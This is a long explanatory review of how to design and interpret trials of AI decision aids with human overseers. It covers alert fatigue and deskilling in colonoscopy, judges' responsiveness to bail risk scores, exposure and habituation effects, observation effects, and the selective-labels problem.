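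Alert fatigue might set in within a single day. Huang, Michal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, analysed 1,700 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) at a Montreal hospital. In about half of them, an AI marked possible growths on the screen. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). With the AI, the rate was 49.9% in a doctor's first three procedures of the day and 39.9% in later ones. Without it, the rates were 39.4% and 40.9%.

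Ordinary tiredness should have lowered detection rates both with and without the AI, so the pattern suggests that doctors stopped responding to the alerts. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. The change over the day was 11.5 points worse with the AI than without it, and the published intervals imply a 95% range from about 24 points worse to no difference. Detection rates also can't show whether a doctor ignored an alert.

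### How one case affects the next

Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the design of a trial can change how people respond to an AI. They describe a judge who sees risk scores for some defendants. The judge's *responsiveness* is the probability of following a recommendation that differs from what the judge would have decided alone. In their models, responsiveness depends on three things that researchers control.

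A judge's response to an AI's advice may depend on the share of cases in which the judge sees it. People like to decide consistently, so a judge who rarely sees the advice may ignore it even when it is there. The response may also depend on the rate of high-risk flags, which depends on the threshold that researchers choose. A judge can act on only so many flags and may start to disregard the rest, although Raji and Liu admit that the evidence is mixed, since some studies find that overloaded people rely on the algorithm more. Frequent visible errors also lower trust, but only if the judge learns how earlier cases turned out before deciding later ones.

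In the simplest version of the exposure model, responsiveness after $i$ cases is

$$J_{i+1} = b + a \cdot \frac{1}{i}\sum_{m=1}^{i} Z_m,$$

where $b$ is the judge's starting responsiveness, $Z_m$ is 1 if the judge saw the advice on case $m$ and 0 if not, and $a$ measures how much exposure matters. For flags and errors, the plus sign becomes a minus and the sum counts only cases in which the judge saw a high-risk flag or a mistaken prediction.

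Most analyses of trials assume that treating one case doesn't affect the outcome of any other. This is part of the *stable unit treatment value assumption*, or SUTVA, and it allows us to write $D_i(1)$ for "the decision in case $i$ with advice". If how a judge responds to advice depends on earlier cases, $D_i(1)$ could refer to more than one decision. For example, a judge might follow the advice on case 50 after seeing advice on all 49 earlier cases, but ignore it after seeing advice on only five of them.

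Suppose $b = 0.3$, $a = 0.4$, and following every recommendation would raise the share of defendants detained by 20 percentage points. A judge who always sees the advice ends up with a responsiveness of 0.7, so the AI raises detentions by 14 points. A judge who sees it in a random half of cases ends up at 0.5, so the trial's estimate is 10 points. This estimate correctly measures the effect during the trial, but it understates what happens when the court adopts the score for everyone. Raji and Liu prove that in this model the gap is always $a/2$ times the effect of full compliance, here 4 points. In the high-risk-flag model, the trial instead overstates the effect of full use, because a judge who sees the score in only half of cases also sees fewer flags and stays more responsive.

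In the extreme case, a judge ignores the advice until it appears in more than, say, 60% of cases, and always follows it after that. A trial that shows the advice in half of cases would find no effect.

Raji and Liu tried out the models on data from the Dane County bail trial, in which a single judge saw the score for even-numbered cases. They simulated two or three judges and measured the effect of the score on whether a judge demanded cash bail or released the defendant on a signature. When one simulated judge saw every score and another saw none, the measured effect was larger than when each saw half. The difference was as much as tenfold for some groups of defendants but small for white men. The measured effect was smaller when the threshold was lower, which produced more high-risk flags, and when the recommendations were less accurate.

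The simulation can't show that judges behave this way, because Raji and Liu built the behaviour into it. They also used the real judge's decisions as the ones that simulated judges would make unaided, although the real judge had seen the score in about half of those cases. And a tenfold change can be small in absolute terms if the original effect was close to zero. But the simulation does show that fairly simple habits among judges could change a trial's result a great deal, even if the AI and the defendants stayed the same.

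The original analysis of the Dane County trial tested for spillover between cases and found none that was statistically significant. Raji and Liu point out that this test would miss an effect that depends on the overall share of cases with a score. The test reshuffles which cases came with a score but keeps that share at about half, so if the judge's responsiveness depends on the share, it is nearly the same in every reshuffle. Detecting such an effect requires several judges who see the score in different shares of their cases.

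### Four effects instead of one

A trial in which some people always have the AI and others never do avoids the distortion from partial exposure, but it can't separate the AI's effect on a first-time user from the effect of months of use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose estimating four effects. The average outcome in period $t$ is written $\bar{Y}_t(\text{before}, \text{now})$, where 1 means with the AI and 0 means without it. For example, $\bar{Y}_t(0,1)$ is the average outcome if everyone gets the AI for the first time in period $t$.

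| Effect | What it compares | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Global, $\tau_t$ | Having the AI all along with never having it | $\bar{Y}_t(1,1) - \bar{Y}_t(0,0)$ |
| Immediate, $\delta_t$ | Getting the AI for the first time now with never having it | $\bar{Y}_t(0,1) - \bar{Y}_t(0,0)$ |
| Habituation, $\Delta_t$ | Having the AI all along with getting it for the first time now | $\bar{Y}_t(1,1) - \bar{Y}_t(0,1)$ |
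| Skilling, $\lambda_t$ | Losing the AI now, after having it all along, with never having it | $\bar{Y}_t(1,0) - \bar{Y}_t(0,0)$ |

Adding the immediate and habituation effects gives the global effect, because the term for first-time users cancels:

$$\delta_t + \Delta_t = \left[\bar{Y}_t(0,1) - \bar{Y}_t(0,0)\right] + \left[\bar{Y}_t(1,1) - \bar{Y}_t(0,1)\right] = \tau_t.$$

Here is an invented example in which an early gain becomes a loss. Overseers working alone decide 80 of every 100 cases correctly, and the AI alone gets 77 right. At first, overseers take the AI's advice only when they are unsure, and together they get 86 right. But they check less each month, and by period 4 they accept all of the AI's advice, so they get 77 right, fewer than they would working alone.

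| Correct decisions per 100 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never had the AI | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Has the AI for the first time | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| Has had the AI all along | 86 | 83 | 80 | 77 |
| Has just lost the AI | – | 79 | 78 | 76 |
| **Immediate effect** | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| **Habituation effect** | 0 | −3 | −6 | −9 |
| **Global effect** | +6 | +3 | 0 | −3 |
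| **Skilling effect** | – | −1 | −2 | −4 |

Pooling all four periods of the trial would give an average gain of 1.5 correct decisions per 100 from the AI, even though the AI would be doing harm by the time anyone read the report.

The immediate effect suggests that an organisation shouldn't drop the AI yet, because overseers who haven't fallen into the habit still gain six correct decisions. An organisation that knew only the global effect in period 4 might well drop it. Wang and Baiocchi suggest responding to this pattern with regular retraining, or by showing the AI's advice only on cases where people are likely to find it useful. In the opposite pattern, where habituation makes up for an immediate loss, overseers need to practise on realistic cases before they use the AI on real ones.

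The sign of an effect isn't enough to identify the behaviour behind it. For example, a negative habituation effect could come from overseers who trust the AI too much or from overseers who have started to ignore it, and those problems need different remedies. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews. Counting how often overseers agree with right and wrong outputs, as in the first table, would be a useful check on what they say in the interviews.

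The global effect can also change over time for reasons other than exposure to the AI. Cases may get harder, or staff may gain experience they would have gained anyway. These changes show up in the immediate effect, which is measured in people with no earlier contact with the AI. In the example, the immediate effect stays at six, so the whole decline in the global effect comes from habituation.

### Some people gain the AI and others lose it

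A standard stepped-wedge rollout can't estimate the skilling effect, because nobody ever loses the AI. Wang and Baiocchi's *double-wedge* design adds people who start with the AI and lose it at staggered dates. It also includes some people who always have the AI and some who never do. The table splits 100 overseers among the eight groups this makes for four periods, using Wang and Baiocchi's formula, which minimizes the worst-case combined error of the four estimates.

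| Group | Overseers | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never has the AI | 18 | – | – | – | – |
| Gains it in period 2 | 12 | – | AI | AI | AI |
| Gains it in period 3 | 13 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Gains it in period 4 | 15 | – | – | – | AI |
| Loses it in period 2 | 8 | AI | – | – | – |
| Loses it in period 3 | 9 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Loses it in period 4 | 10 | AI | AI | AI | – |
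| Always has the AI | 15 | AI | AI | AI | AI |

In period 3, 25 overseers have had the AI all along: 15 who always have it and 10 who will lose it in period 4. Another 33 have never had it, including 15 who will gain it in period 4. Comparing the 25 with the 33 gives the global effect. Comparing the 13 overseers who have just gained the AI with the 33 gives the immediate effect, and comparing them with the 25 gives the habituation effect. Comparing the nine who have just lost the AI with the 33 gives the skilling effect.

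Each comparison is between groups in the same period, so a trend that affects everyone cancels out. The estimates require that overseers in different groups don't influence each other, which the Kenyan clinics could not fully guarantee. They also require that nobody responds to a change before it happens. An endoscopist who knows that the AI will be removed next month may start looking more carefully this month, so it is better not to announce the dates far in advance.

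The drawback of the double-wedge trial is that its groups are small and each comparison leaves out many overseers. In period 3, the 20 overseers who switched in period 2 don't contribute to any comparison. In period 4, only 33 of the 100 overseers contribute to the estimate of the global effect, whereas all 100 would in an ordinary trial with 50 in each arm. The double-wedge trial would need about three times as many overseers to estimate the global effect in the last period with the same precision. Its estimate of the skilling effect is even less precise because it uses the smallest groups.

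Wang and Baiocchi conclude that a trial with few overseers may do better to give the AI to only half of them. Adding more groups is worthwhile when a pilot study or experience gives reason to expect the overseers' behaviour to change.

### Biased but precise, or unbiased but noisy

The cheapest and most precise alternative is to decide case by case whether the overseer gets the AI. But then no overseer uses the AI on every case, which brings back Raji and Liu's problem.

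Wang and Baiocchi worked out how large the resulting error is when overseers change in three different ways. Let $p$ be the share of cases with the AI, $\mu$ the AI's accuracy, and $\beta$ the amount by which a history of constant use raises the chance that an overseer agrees with the AI. In a long trial with growing automation bias, the estimated global effect is off by

$$-(1-p)(2\mu - 1)\beta.$$

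With the AI on half of cases, an accuracy of 90% and $\beta = 0.2$, the trial underestimates the AI's benefit by 8 percentage points. If overseers instead become better calibrated, the same numbers give an underestimate of 10 points. If they develop alert fatigue, the trial overestimates the benefit, but by less than one point. In that model only the AI's mistakes cause fatigue, and an AI that is right 90% of the time makes few. (The error from fatigue peaks at an accuracy of 75%. A better AI causes less fatigue, and a worse one gives advice that people lose little by ignoring.)

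Automation bias makes the AI look less useful than it is in the model because overseers are assumed to be just as likely to agree with the AI when it is wrong as when it is right. An unaided overseer can then never be more accurate than an AI that beats a coin toss, so deferring to it more always helps. That won't hold where people are better than the AI or know when to distrust it. In the four-period example above, overseers who had the AI on only half of their cases would presumably take longer to start accepting everything, and the trial would make the AI look better than it is. Researchers therefore can't simply correct the trial's estimate unless they already know how overseers are changing.

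A biased design can still give more accurate estimates if it has much less random error. Wang and Baiocchi compared the designs by their root mean squared error, which combines bias and random error. The table shows roughly how many overseers a trial needs before the double wedge has the smaller root mean squared error for the global effect, averaged over time.

| How overseers change | $\beta$ of 0.05 | $\beta$ of 0.1 | $\beta$ of 0.2 |
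|---|---|---|---|
| Growing automation bias | 3,678 | 833 | 175 |
| Better calibration | 1,247 | 260 | Better at every size tested |
| Growing alert fatigue (negative $\beta$) | Worse at every size tested | Worse at every size tested | 5,827 |

These thresholds are high. In the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the median number of decision-makers was 89. For a trial of that size, case-by-case assignment will often give the better estimate of the global effect, even though that estimate is biased. But it offers no straightforward way to estimate the immediate, habituation and skilling effects, so an organisation can't use it to find out whether an early benefit is wearing off.

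Few trials have looked for such changes at all. Wang and Baiocchi's review covers 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, from papers published between January 2023 and June 2026. Only 51 of them, or 19%, took explicit steps to measure how the effect changes with repeated use or what lingers after the AI is gone. Every trial included people who used the algorithm more than once. Many were probably too short to show much, since the median number of decisions per person was 28, and three-quarters took place in a laboratory or used written scenarios. (An AI tool did the search and the screening. Wang then checked the extracted data by hand and corrected 36 entries on this very question, so the count of 51 is best read as approximate.)

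### What the framework leaves out

Wang and Baiocchi assume an algorithm that stays fixed throughout the trial and gives a single recommendation on one discrete decision at a time, and they leave other cases to future work. AI Consult doesn't fit any of these assumptions well. It comments in free text on several parts of a visit, so an officer can follow one piece of advice and ignore another, and "agreement with the AI" has no single meaning. A company may also update a language model during the trial, and overseers would then bring habits from the old version to the new one. Some systems adapt to the person using them, so the AI and the overseer change together and the four effects no longer describe the overseer alone.

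The assumption of one decision per period is a problem even with a simple algorithm, because in practice a period would last a week or a month and include dozens of cases. The "immediate" effect would then include habituation that occurs during the period. If the Montreal pattern is real, and doctors tire of alerts after three procedures, monthly averages would hide it. Researchers can reduce the problem by analysing the first few cases after each switch separately, but an estimate from so few cases would be noisy.

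### Do people lose their skills?

The best-known evidence of a negative skilling effect comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced a polyp-detecting AI in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. After that, the AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after the introduction, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

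Before the AI arrived, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without the AI, they found at least one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

On days with the AI in the same months, the detection rate was 25.3%. Anyone comparing days with and without the AI would conclude that it raised detection by 2.9 points, although that difference could easily be chance. Compared with the months before the AI, detection with the AI was 3.1 points lower. In Wang and Baiocchi's terms, a comparison between people who have all grown used to the AI estimates

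$$\bar{Y}_t(1,1) - \bar{Y}_t(1,0) = \tau_t - \lambda_t,$$

which is larger than the global effect whenever people have lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the benefit that earlier randomised trials found. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in those trials' control arms had used the AI before. That seems fair, but it also means that future trials should report it.

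These findings depend on the months before the AI was introduced being a fair guide to what would have happened without it, and there are good reasons to doubt that they are. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 in the first phase to 1,382 in the second. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, because of differences not reflected in their age and sex. Doctors may also have hurried because they were busier. The study has no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers an important gap.

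Another reason for caution is that unusually high rates tend to fall back on their own. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain the large drops at the best centres. The largest drop, 12.1 points, came at the centre that had started with the highest rate, 39.7%. Among the endoscopists, the five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men started lower, and their rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance.

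They also argue that experienced doctors' skills would hardly change in so short a time, so a general trend is unlikely to be the cause. But by the same argument, it would be surprising if the AI had eroded those skills within three months. If the AI did cause the drop, a loss of attention seems more likely than a loss of ability. Doctors who are used to seeing a box around each polyp may look less carefully on days when they work without the AI. A loss of attention would be just as bad for those patients, but it would probably be easier to reverse.

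Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* says the Polish study shows how quickly AI can erode human abilities, but an observational study cannot establish that. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls the study an early signal and reports no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

The closest follow-up study suggests the opposite. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had an AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The study measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

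| | Before the AI | With the AI | After losing the AI | Odds ratio, after vs before (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it, and neither group clearly gained or lost skill afterwards. This is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced group, the interval is consistent with a drop of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after losing access to the AI. The study also had no group that never used the AI, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill among the inexperienced endoscopists, whose last phase came well over a year after their first.

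Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the harm may fade once doctors stop using the AI. A Japanese study makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists for three years at a hospital where half of the examination rooms had an AI. Detection without the AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had started with high detection rates. But this study was also observational, and skills could have improved for other reasons over three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* adds that the research team included developers of the AI.

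Most randomised evidence on AI and skill is about learning. Scientific American reports that the AI company Anthropic had 52 software engineers do a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The result suggests that people learn less from a task when an AI helps them with it, but it doesn't show that they lose skills they already have. Losing skills may take much longer than any of these trials lasted. The same article describes accountants who had forgotten how to do several routine tasks after more than a decade with an automated (non-AI) system.

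A trial of deskilling needs only two of the double-wedge groups: endoscopists who never get the AI, and endoscopists who use it for some months and then lose it. Comparing the two groups over the same weeks would remove the effects of a suspended screening programme or a changing waiting list. To have 80% power to detect a drop from 28.4% to 22.4%, the trial would need about 820 colonoscopies in each group if their results were independent. With 50 colonoscopies per endoscopist and an intracluster correlation of 0.02, it would need about 33 endoscopists per group and 3,300 colonoscopies in all. The Norwegian study had more colonoscopies but only a fifth as many endoscopists.

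## Do overseers behave differently because they are being studied?

Endoscopists who know that researchers are counting the polyps they find may inspect the bowel more carefully than usual, with or without an AI. This is an *observation effect*, a change in behaviour caused by taking part in a study. It may end as soon as the researchers leave, unlike habits formed over months of practice.

The tendency of people to behave differently because they are being studied is best known as the Hawthorne effect, after a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago where engineers experimented with the lighting between 1924 and 1927. According to popular accounts, output rose after every change, even when the light got dimmer. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, found the original data, which most experts thought had been lost, and saw no such pattern.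 The engineers always introduced new lighting on a Monday. Output rose on those Mondays, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because Saturday output was always low. Output was also 3 to 4% higher during the experiments than before they began, but that difference disappeared in a stricter comparison within the same room and month.

Later research gives better evidence. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, covered 19 studies designed to measure the effect, and 12 found some statistically significant sign of it. The eight that tested the effect of being observed or knowing about the study had a pooled odds ratio of 1.21 (95% interval 1.03 to 1.41), which would raise the rate of a behavior from 50% to about 55%. The results varied so much that McCambridge and colleagues doubt there is a single effect. Berkhout,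 Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, pooled 15 later studies and got an odds ratio of 1.41, but it was 1.04 in the better studies and 1.79 in the weaker ones.

For some tasks, though, the effect is large. Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026), in *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, used dispensers that logged every use of hand sanitiser in a German intensive care unit. On ten mornings, a student stood in two of the rooms and openly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands when they should. Staff used the dispensers 3.9 times per patient per hour on those mornings, compared with 2.6 times in the same rooms on other mornings. Use dropped again as soon as the student left. The amount of sanitiser per use, which the student wasn't recording, hardly changed.

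While the student watched, staff cleaned their hands on 70% of the occasions that required it. Rahe and colleagues put the unobserved rate at 53%, but their counts imply a drop of a third, to about 47%. A hygiene specialist whom the staff knew well had usually recorded 80 to 85% in the same unit, so the rate seems to depend on who is watching.

### When the comparison survives

Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average outcomes in routine use with and without the AI, and let $h_1$ and $h_0$ be the amounts by which observation changes them. A trial then estimates

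$$(\mu_1 + h_1) - (\mu_0 + h_0) = (\mu_1 - \mu_0) + (h_1 - h_0).$$

If observation changes both arms by the same amount, the last term is zero and the difference between the arms is correct. The level in each arm still doesn't accurately predict the level in routine use. Berkhout and colleagues had this problem in a French trial of waiting-room posters promoting flu vaccination. Uptake rose by about 3% in practices with and without the posters, while it fell by 2.4% across the district. The finding that posters made no difference may well be correct, but the uptake seen in the trial is not a reliable forecast for other practices.

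Whether observation changes both arms by "the same amount" also depends on whether the change is measured as a ratio or a difference. If observation halves the error rate in both arms, from 4% to 2% in one and from 2% to 1% in the other, the ratio between the arms is unchanged, but the difference shrinks from two percentage points to one.

The comparison is biased when $h_1$ and $h_0$ differ. Suppose an AI errs in 5% of cases, people working without it err in 2% both during the trial and afterwards, and overseers never spoil the AI's good outputs. If overseers catch 80% of the AI's errors during the trial, when they know that researchers are checking, but only 50% afterwards, missed errors rise from 1% to 2.5% of all cases.

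| Errors as a share of all cases | During the trial | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Human-alone | 2% | 2% |
| AI-alone | 5% | 5% |
| Human-with-AI | 1% | 2.5% |

In the trial, the AI would appear to halve people's error rate, but in routine use it would raise that rate by a quarter. Human checks would still help in routine use, but they would cut the AI's error rate by 2.5 percentage points instead of four.

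A fall from 80% to 50% is an odds ratio of 4, far larger than the average of 1.21 that McCambridge and colleagues found. With the average effect, overseers who catch 50% of errors in routine use would catch about 55% in a trial, which would hardly matter. But *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports a similar gap in an intensive care unit in São Paulo, where electronic readings showed that staff cleaned their hands on 70.6% of occasions with an observer present and 40.3% without one. That is an odds ratio of about 3.6, although the 40.3% comes from an upgraded system that also ran at night.

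Checking an AI may be more like hand washing than like the average task. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* reports that the effect of being observed on hand washing depends on how many opportunities there are to wash, how low the usual rate is and how easy it is to comply. An overseer may likewise see AI outputs all day, skip many of the checks, and find it easy to look for ten seconds longer when someone is watching.

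Overseers in the AI arm also know more about what the researchers want, because they have been trained on the system and told to check it, while the controls carry on with familiar work. *Substantial and sustained improvement of serrated polyp detection* reports a Dutch trial of training in polyp detection, without AI, in which the trained endoscopists knew they were in a study and the untrained ones did not. That knowledge could have raised detection in the trained group alone.

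Clinicians in the control group may also change their behavior, working harder to prove that they don't need the AI. Methodologists call this *compensatory rivalry*, and it makes the trial understate the AI's benefit. It is one possible reason why the Kenyan officers without AI Consult started writing longer notes but didn't get better at avoiding problems, since the notes were what reviewers would read.

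### What changes when AI use is visible

The most direct evidence comes from *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), for which Almog hired 450 freelancers to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could then switch. All knew that a personnel specialist would evaluate them and that good evaluations could lead to better-paid work. The specialist would see only accuracy for some freelancers, but for others would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

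When their use of the AI was visible rather than private, workers switched in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They also spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers became no better at choosing when to switch. Many seem to have feared that following the AI would make them look unsure of their own judgment. That fear had some basis, because when Almog rehired workers to evaluate one another, they penalised three extra uses of the AI slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their pay depended only on choosing an accurate partner.

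In a companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants had nothing to gain financially from making a good impression. Even so, those whose AI use was visible followed its advice 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, who followed it 44% of the time.

Many trials of oversight log every override. If overseers know this, they may override more often to show that they are thinking for themselves, which would make a good AI look less useful than it is. This distorts the results only if overrides are monitored less closely in routine use than in the trial. A hospital that plans to review its doctors' override rates in routine use should also review them during the trial.

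Keeping a record of an AI's results can also make people more likely to agree with them. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists chest X-rays with made-up AI results, some deliberately wrong. When the result labelled a healthy lung abnormal, the radiologists asked for a needless follow-up scan in 86.0% of readings if they believed the result would stay on file, and in 80.5% if they believed it would be deleted. Without any AI result, the figure was 51.4%. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when its recommendation is on record.

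The difference of 5.5 percentage points between keeping and deleting the result is weak evidence, because it amounts to only about two readings out of 40 (five radiologists each read eight such X-rays). Still, a freelancer may plausibly fear looking dependent on the AI, and a doctor may fear a file showing that they ignored a warning. Researchers should therefore ask who will see the overseer's decisions and what that person might blame the overseer for, rather than assume that observation always makes people more sceptical.

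### Do people perform differently in a study than in the clinic?

Studies of mammography, none of which tested an AI, have compared the same readers in the clinic and the laboratory, with conflicting results. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine radiologists performed better and differed less from one another when they first read mammograms in the clinic than when they reread them in the laboratory. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found that ten readers tended to score higher in the laboratory, though the difference was statistically significant for only a few of them. They point out that clinic readers in earlier studies had information, such as additional images, that laboratory readers lacked.

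Readers may also be more willing to risk false alarms when no patient is affected. With no limit on recalls, five readers in *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography* recalled between 18.5% and 34.0% of cases, compared with about 10% for women at their first screening in Australian practice. They may also have recalled more cases because they expected a test set to contain more cancers than usual.

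The most suggestive evidence involving AI comes from colonoscopy. Several randomised trials found that polyp-detecting software substantially raised detection, but most studies of routine practice found little or no gain. Watkins, Ladabaum and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring human–artificial intelligence interactions in a negative pragmatic trial*, note that the doctors in the randomised trials knew when the AI was on, and that many had helped write the papers. Watkins and colleagues suspect that those doctors also exposed the bowel wall more thoroughly, which the software can't do for them. If they did so mainly when the AI was on, some of the gain attributed to the software came from the doctors' extra care.

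That explanation is unproven, and observation probably doesn't account for the whole gap. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a randomised trial at seven hospitals in which doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with the AI and 37.7% without it. This suggests that taking part in a trial doesn't guarantee a benefit from the AI, but the trial had only 497 patients and could have missed a gain of up to about nine percentage points.

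### Remedies and their costs

Researchers can observe everyone for several weeks before anyone gets the AI. This *baseline period* gives the first burst of effort time to fade and shows how each overseer performs under observation without the AI. It delays the trial and solves only part of the problem, because overseers in the AI arm start a new task under observation, checking the AI, when the baseline ends.

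Researchers can avoid putting an observer in the room by taking outcomes from routine records, as Pedersen and colleagues did when they used a registry to study Norwegian endoscopists. The Dutch researchers mentioned their monitoring only at two training sessions, three years apart. They argue that the monitoring added little because all Dutch endoscopists already have to meet detection targets or face penalties. But organisations keep routine records for their own purposes, and seldom record whether an overseer read the AI's advice before rejecting it.

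*Blinding* the assessors, which means not telling them which arm a case belongs to, removes a different bias. Assessors who expect the AI to help may give its users the benefit of the doubt. In the trial reported in *A novel cloud-based artificial intelligence for real-time detection of colorectal neoplasia*, a blinded pathologist decided which growths were adenomas. But the pathologist could examine only what the endoscopist had removed. If endoscopists searched harder with the AI on, the pathologist would correctly confirm the extra adenomas and the comparison would still be biased. Blinding can also fail if assessors read notes and recognise the AI's phrasing. Asking assessors to guess the arm is an easy way to check whether the blinding worked.

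A few trials also blind the overseers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a deep-learning computer-aided detection system on adenoma detection during colonoscopy*, randomly assigned patients to colonoscopy with a real detection system or a sham one. A sham is much harder to devise for a language model that gives reasons, because overseers would soon notice that its advice was useless. A sham may also be unacceptable where false advice could harm a patient.

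Researchers can also tell overseers that a study is taking place but not which behaviour is being studied. In *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps*, the endoscopists knew whether the AI was on but not the study's design or aims. Withholding this information raises questions of consent, and overseers may still guess what is being studied. Bernstein and colleagues had to exclude one of their six radiologists, who suspected that the experiment was about the radiologists' own behaviour. Observing people without their knowledge is even harder. *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* found that hospital auditors struggled to watch hand washing without staff noticing.

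Researchers can also measure the bias directly by randomly assigning both whether overseers have the AI and whether they know that someone will review their decisions. The difference between the AI's effect with review and its effect without review estimates $h_1 - h_0$. Estimating this difference takes about four times as many cases as estimating the AI's average effect with the same precision.

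Long follow-up helps if the effect of being studied fades. Only two of the studies that McCambridge and colleagues reviewed found effects lasting beyond six months, and both relied on self-reports. But a long trial costs more and gives overseers' habits time to change. If overseers catch fewer errors after a year, they may have stopped performing for the researchers or may have come to trust the AI too much. To help tell which, researchers can bring back a visible observer on randomly chosen days, as in the German hospital. If overseers catch many more errors on those days, they still know how to check but have stopped doing it.

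An organisation should also keep measuring after the trial ends, when the visits and questionnaires have stopped. Detecting a rise in missed errors from 1% to 2.5% with 80% power takes about 1,200 cases in each period, or more if cases handled by the same overseer are alike. Someone must know the right answer for those cases, which may require expert review or planted errors. If the control arm gets the AI as soon as the trial ends, a rise in missed errors could also mean that cases have become harder. Keeping a small random group without the AI for a few more months would help rule that out.

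## How can decisions be scored when outcomes are seen for only some cases?

To count an overseer's mistakes, we need to know the right answer for each case, which is often impossible in a bail court. If a judge releases a defendant who then offends, police records will probably show the mistake, but if the judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody finds out. This is the problem of *selective labels*. Lenders have it too, because they never learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

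### Why accuracy among released people misleads

Scoring an algorithm only on the people a judge released can make its recommendations look safer than they are. Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 1,000 defendants, 300 of whom have threatened a witness. The algorithm's inputs don't include these threats. If released, half of the 300 would offend, compared with 10% of the other 700. The judge knows about the threats, jails the 300 and releases the 700.

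Among the people released, the algorithm's advice was right 90% of the time. If the algorithm decided alone, all 1,000 people would be released, 220 of them would offend, and its advice would be right 78% of the time. Scoring only the people released overstates the algorithm's accuracy because the judge had used their own knowledge to detain people who were more likely to offend.

Counting new offences among all defendants doesn't solve the problem either, because that number falls whenever a court jails more people, including people who posed no risk.

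### What random assignment reveals

Every decision falls into one of four groups, and researchers can count only those in the first column.

| | Released | Jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Would not offend if released | Correct release | Wrongful detention |
| Would offend if released | Missed offender | Correct detention |

Researchers know how many people the judge jailed, but not how many of them would have offended if released. The total error rate (missed offenders plus wrongful detentions) is therefore unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a trial can still measure how much an AI's advice changes that rate.

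Let $M$, $R$ and $W$ be the shares of missed offenders, correct releases and wrongful detentions among all defendants, with a subscript 1 for the arm with the advice and 0 for the arm without it. Let $Q$ be the share of defendants who would not offend if released. The judge either releases or jails each of them, so $Q = R + W$ in each arm. If chance decides which cases get the advice, $Q$ is the same in both arms apart from luck:

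$$R_1 + W_1 = R_0 + W_0.$$

Rearranging gives

$$W_1 - W_0 = -(R_1 - R_0).$$

Each extra correct release means one fewer wrongful detention. The change in total error is then

$$(M_1 + W_1) - (M_0 + W_0) = (M_1 - M_0) - (R_1 - R_0),$$

and everything on the right-hand side comes from people the judge released.

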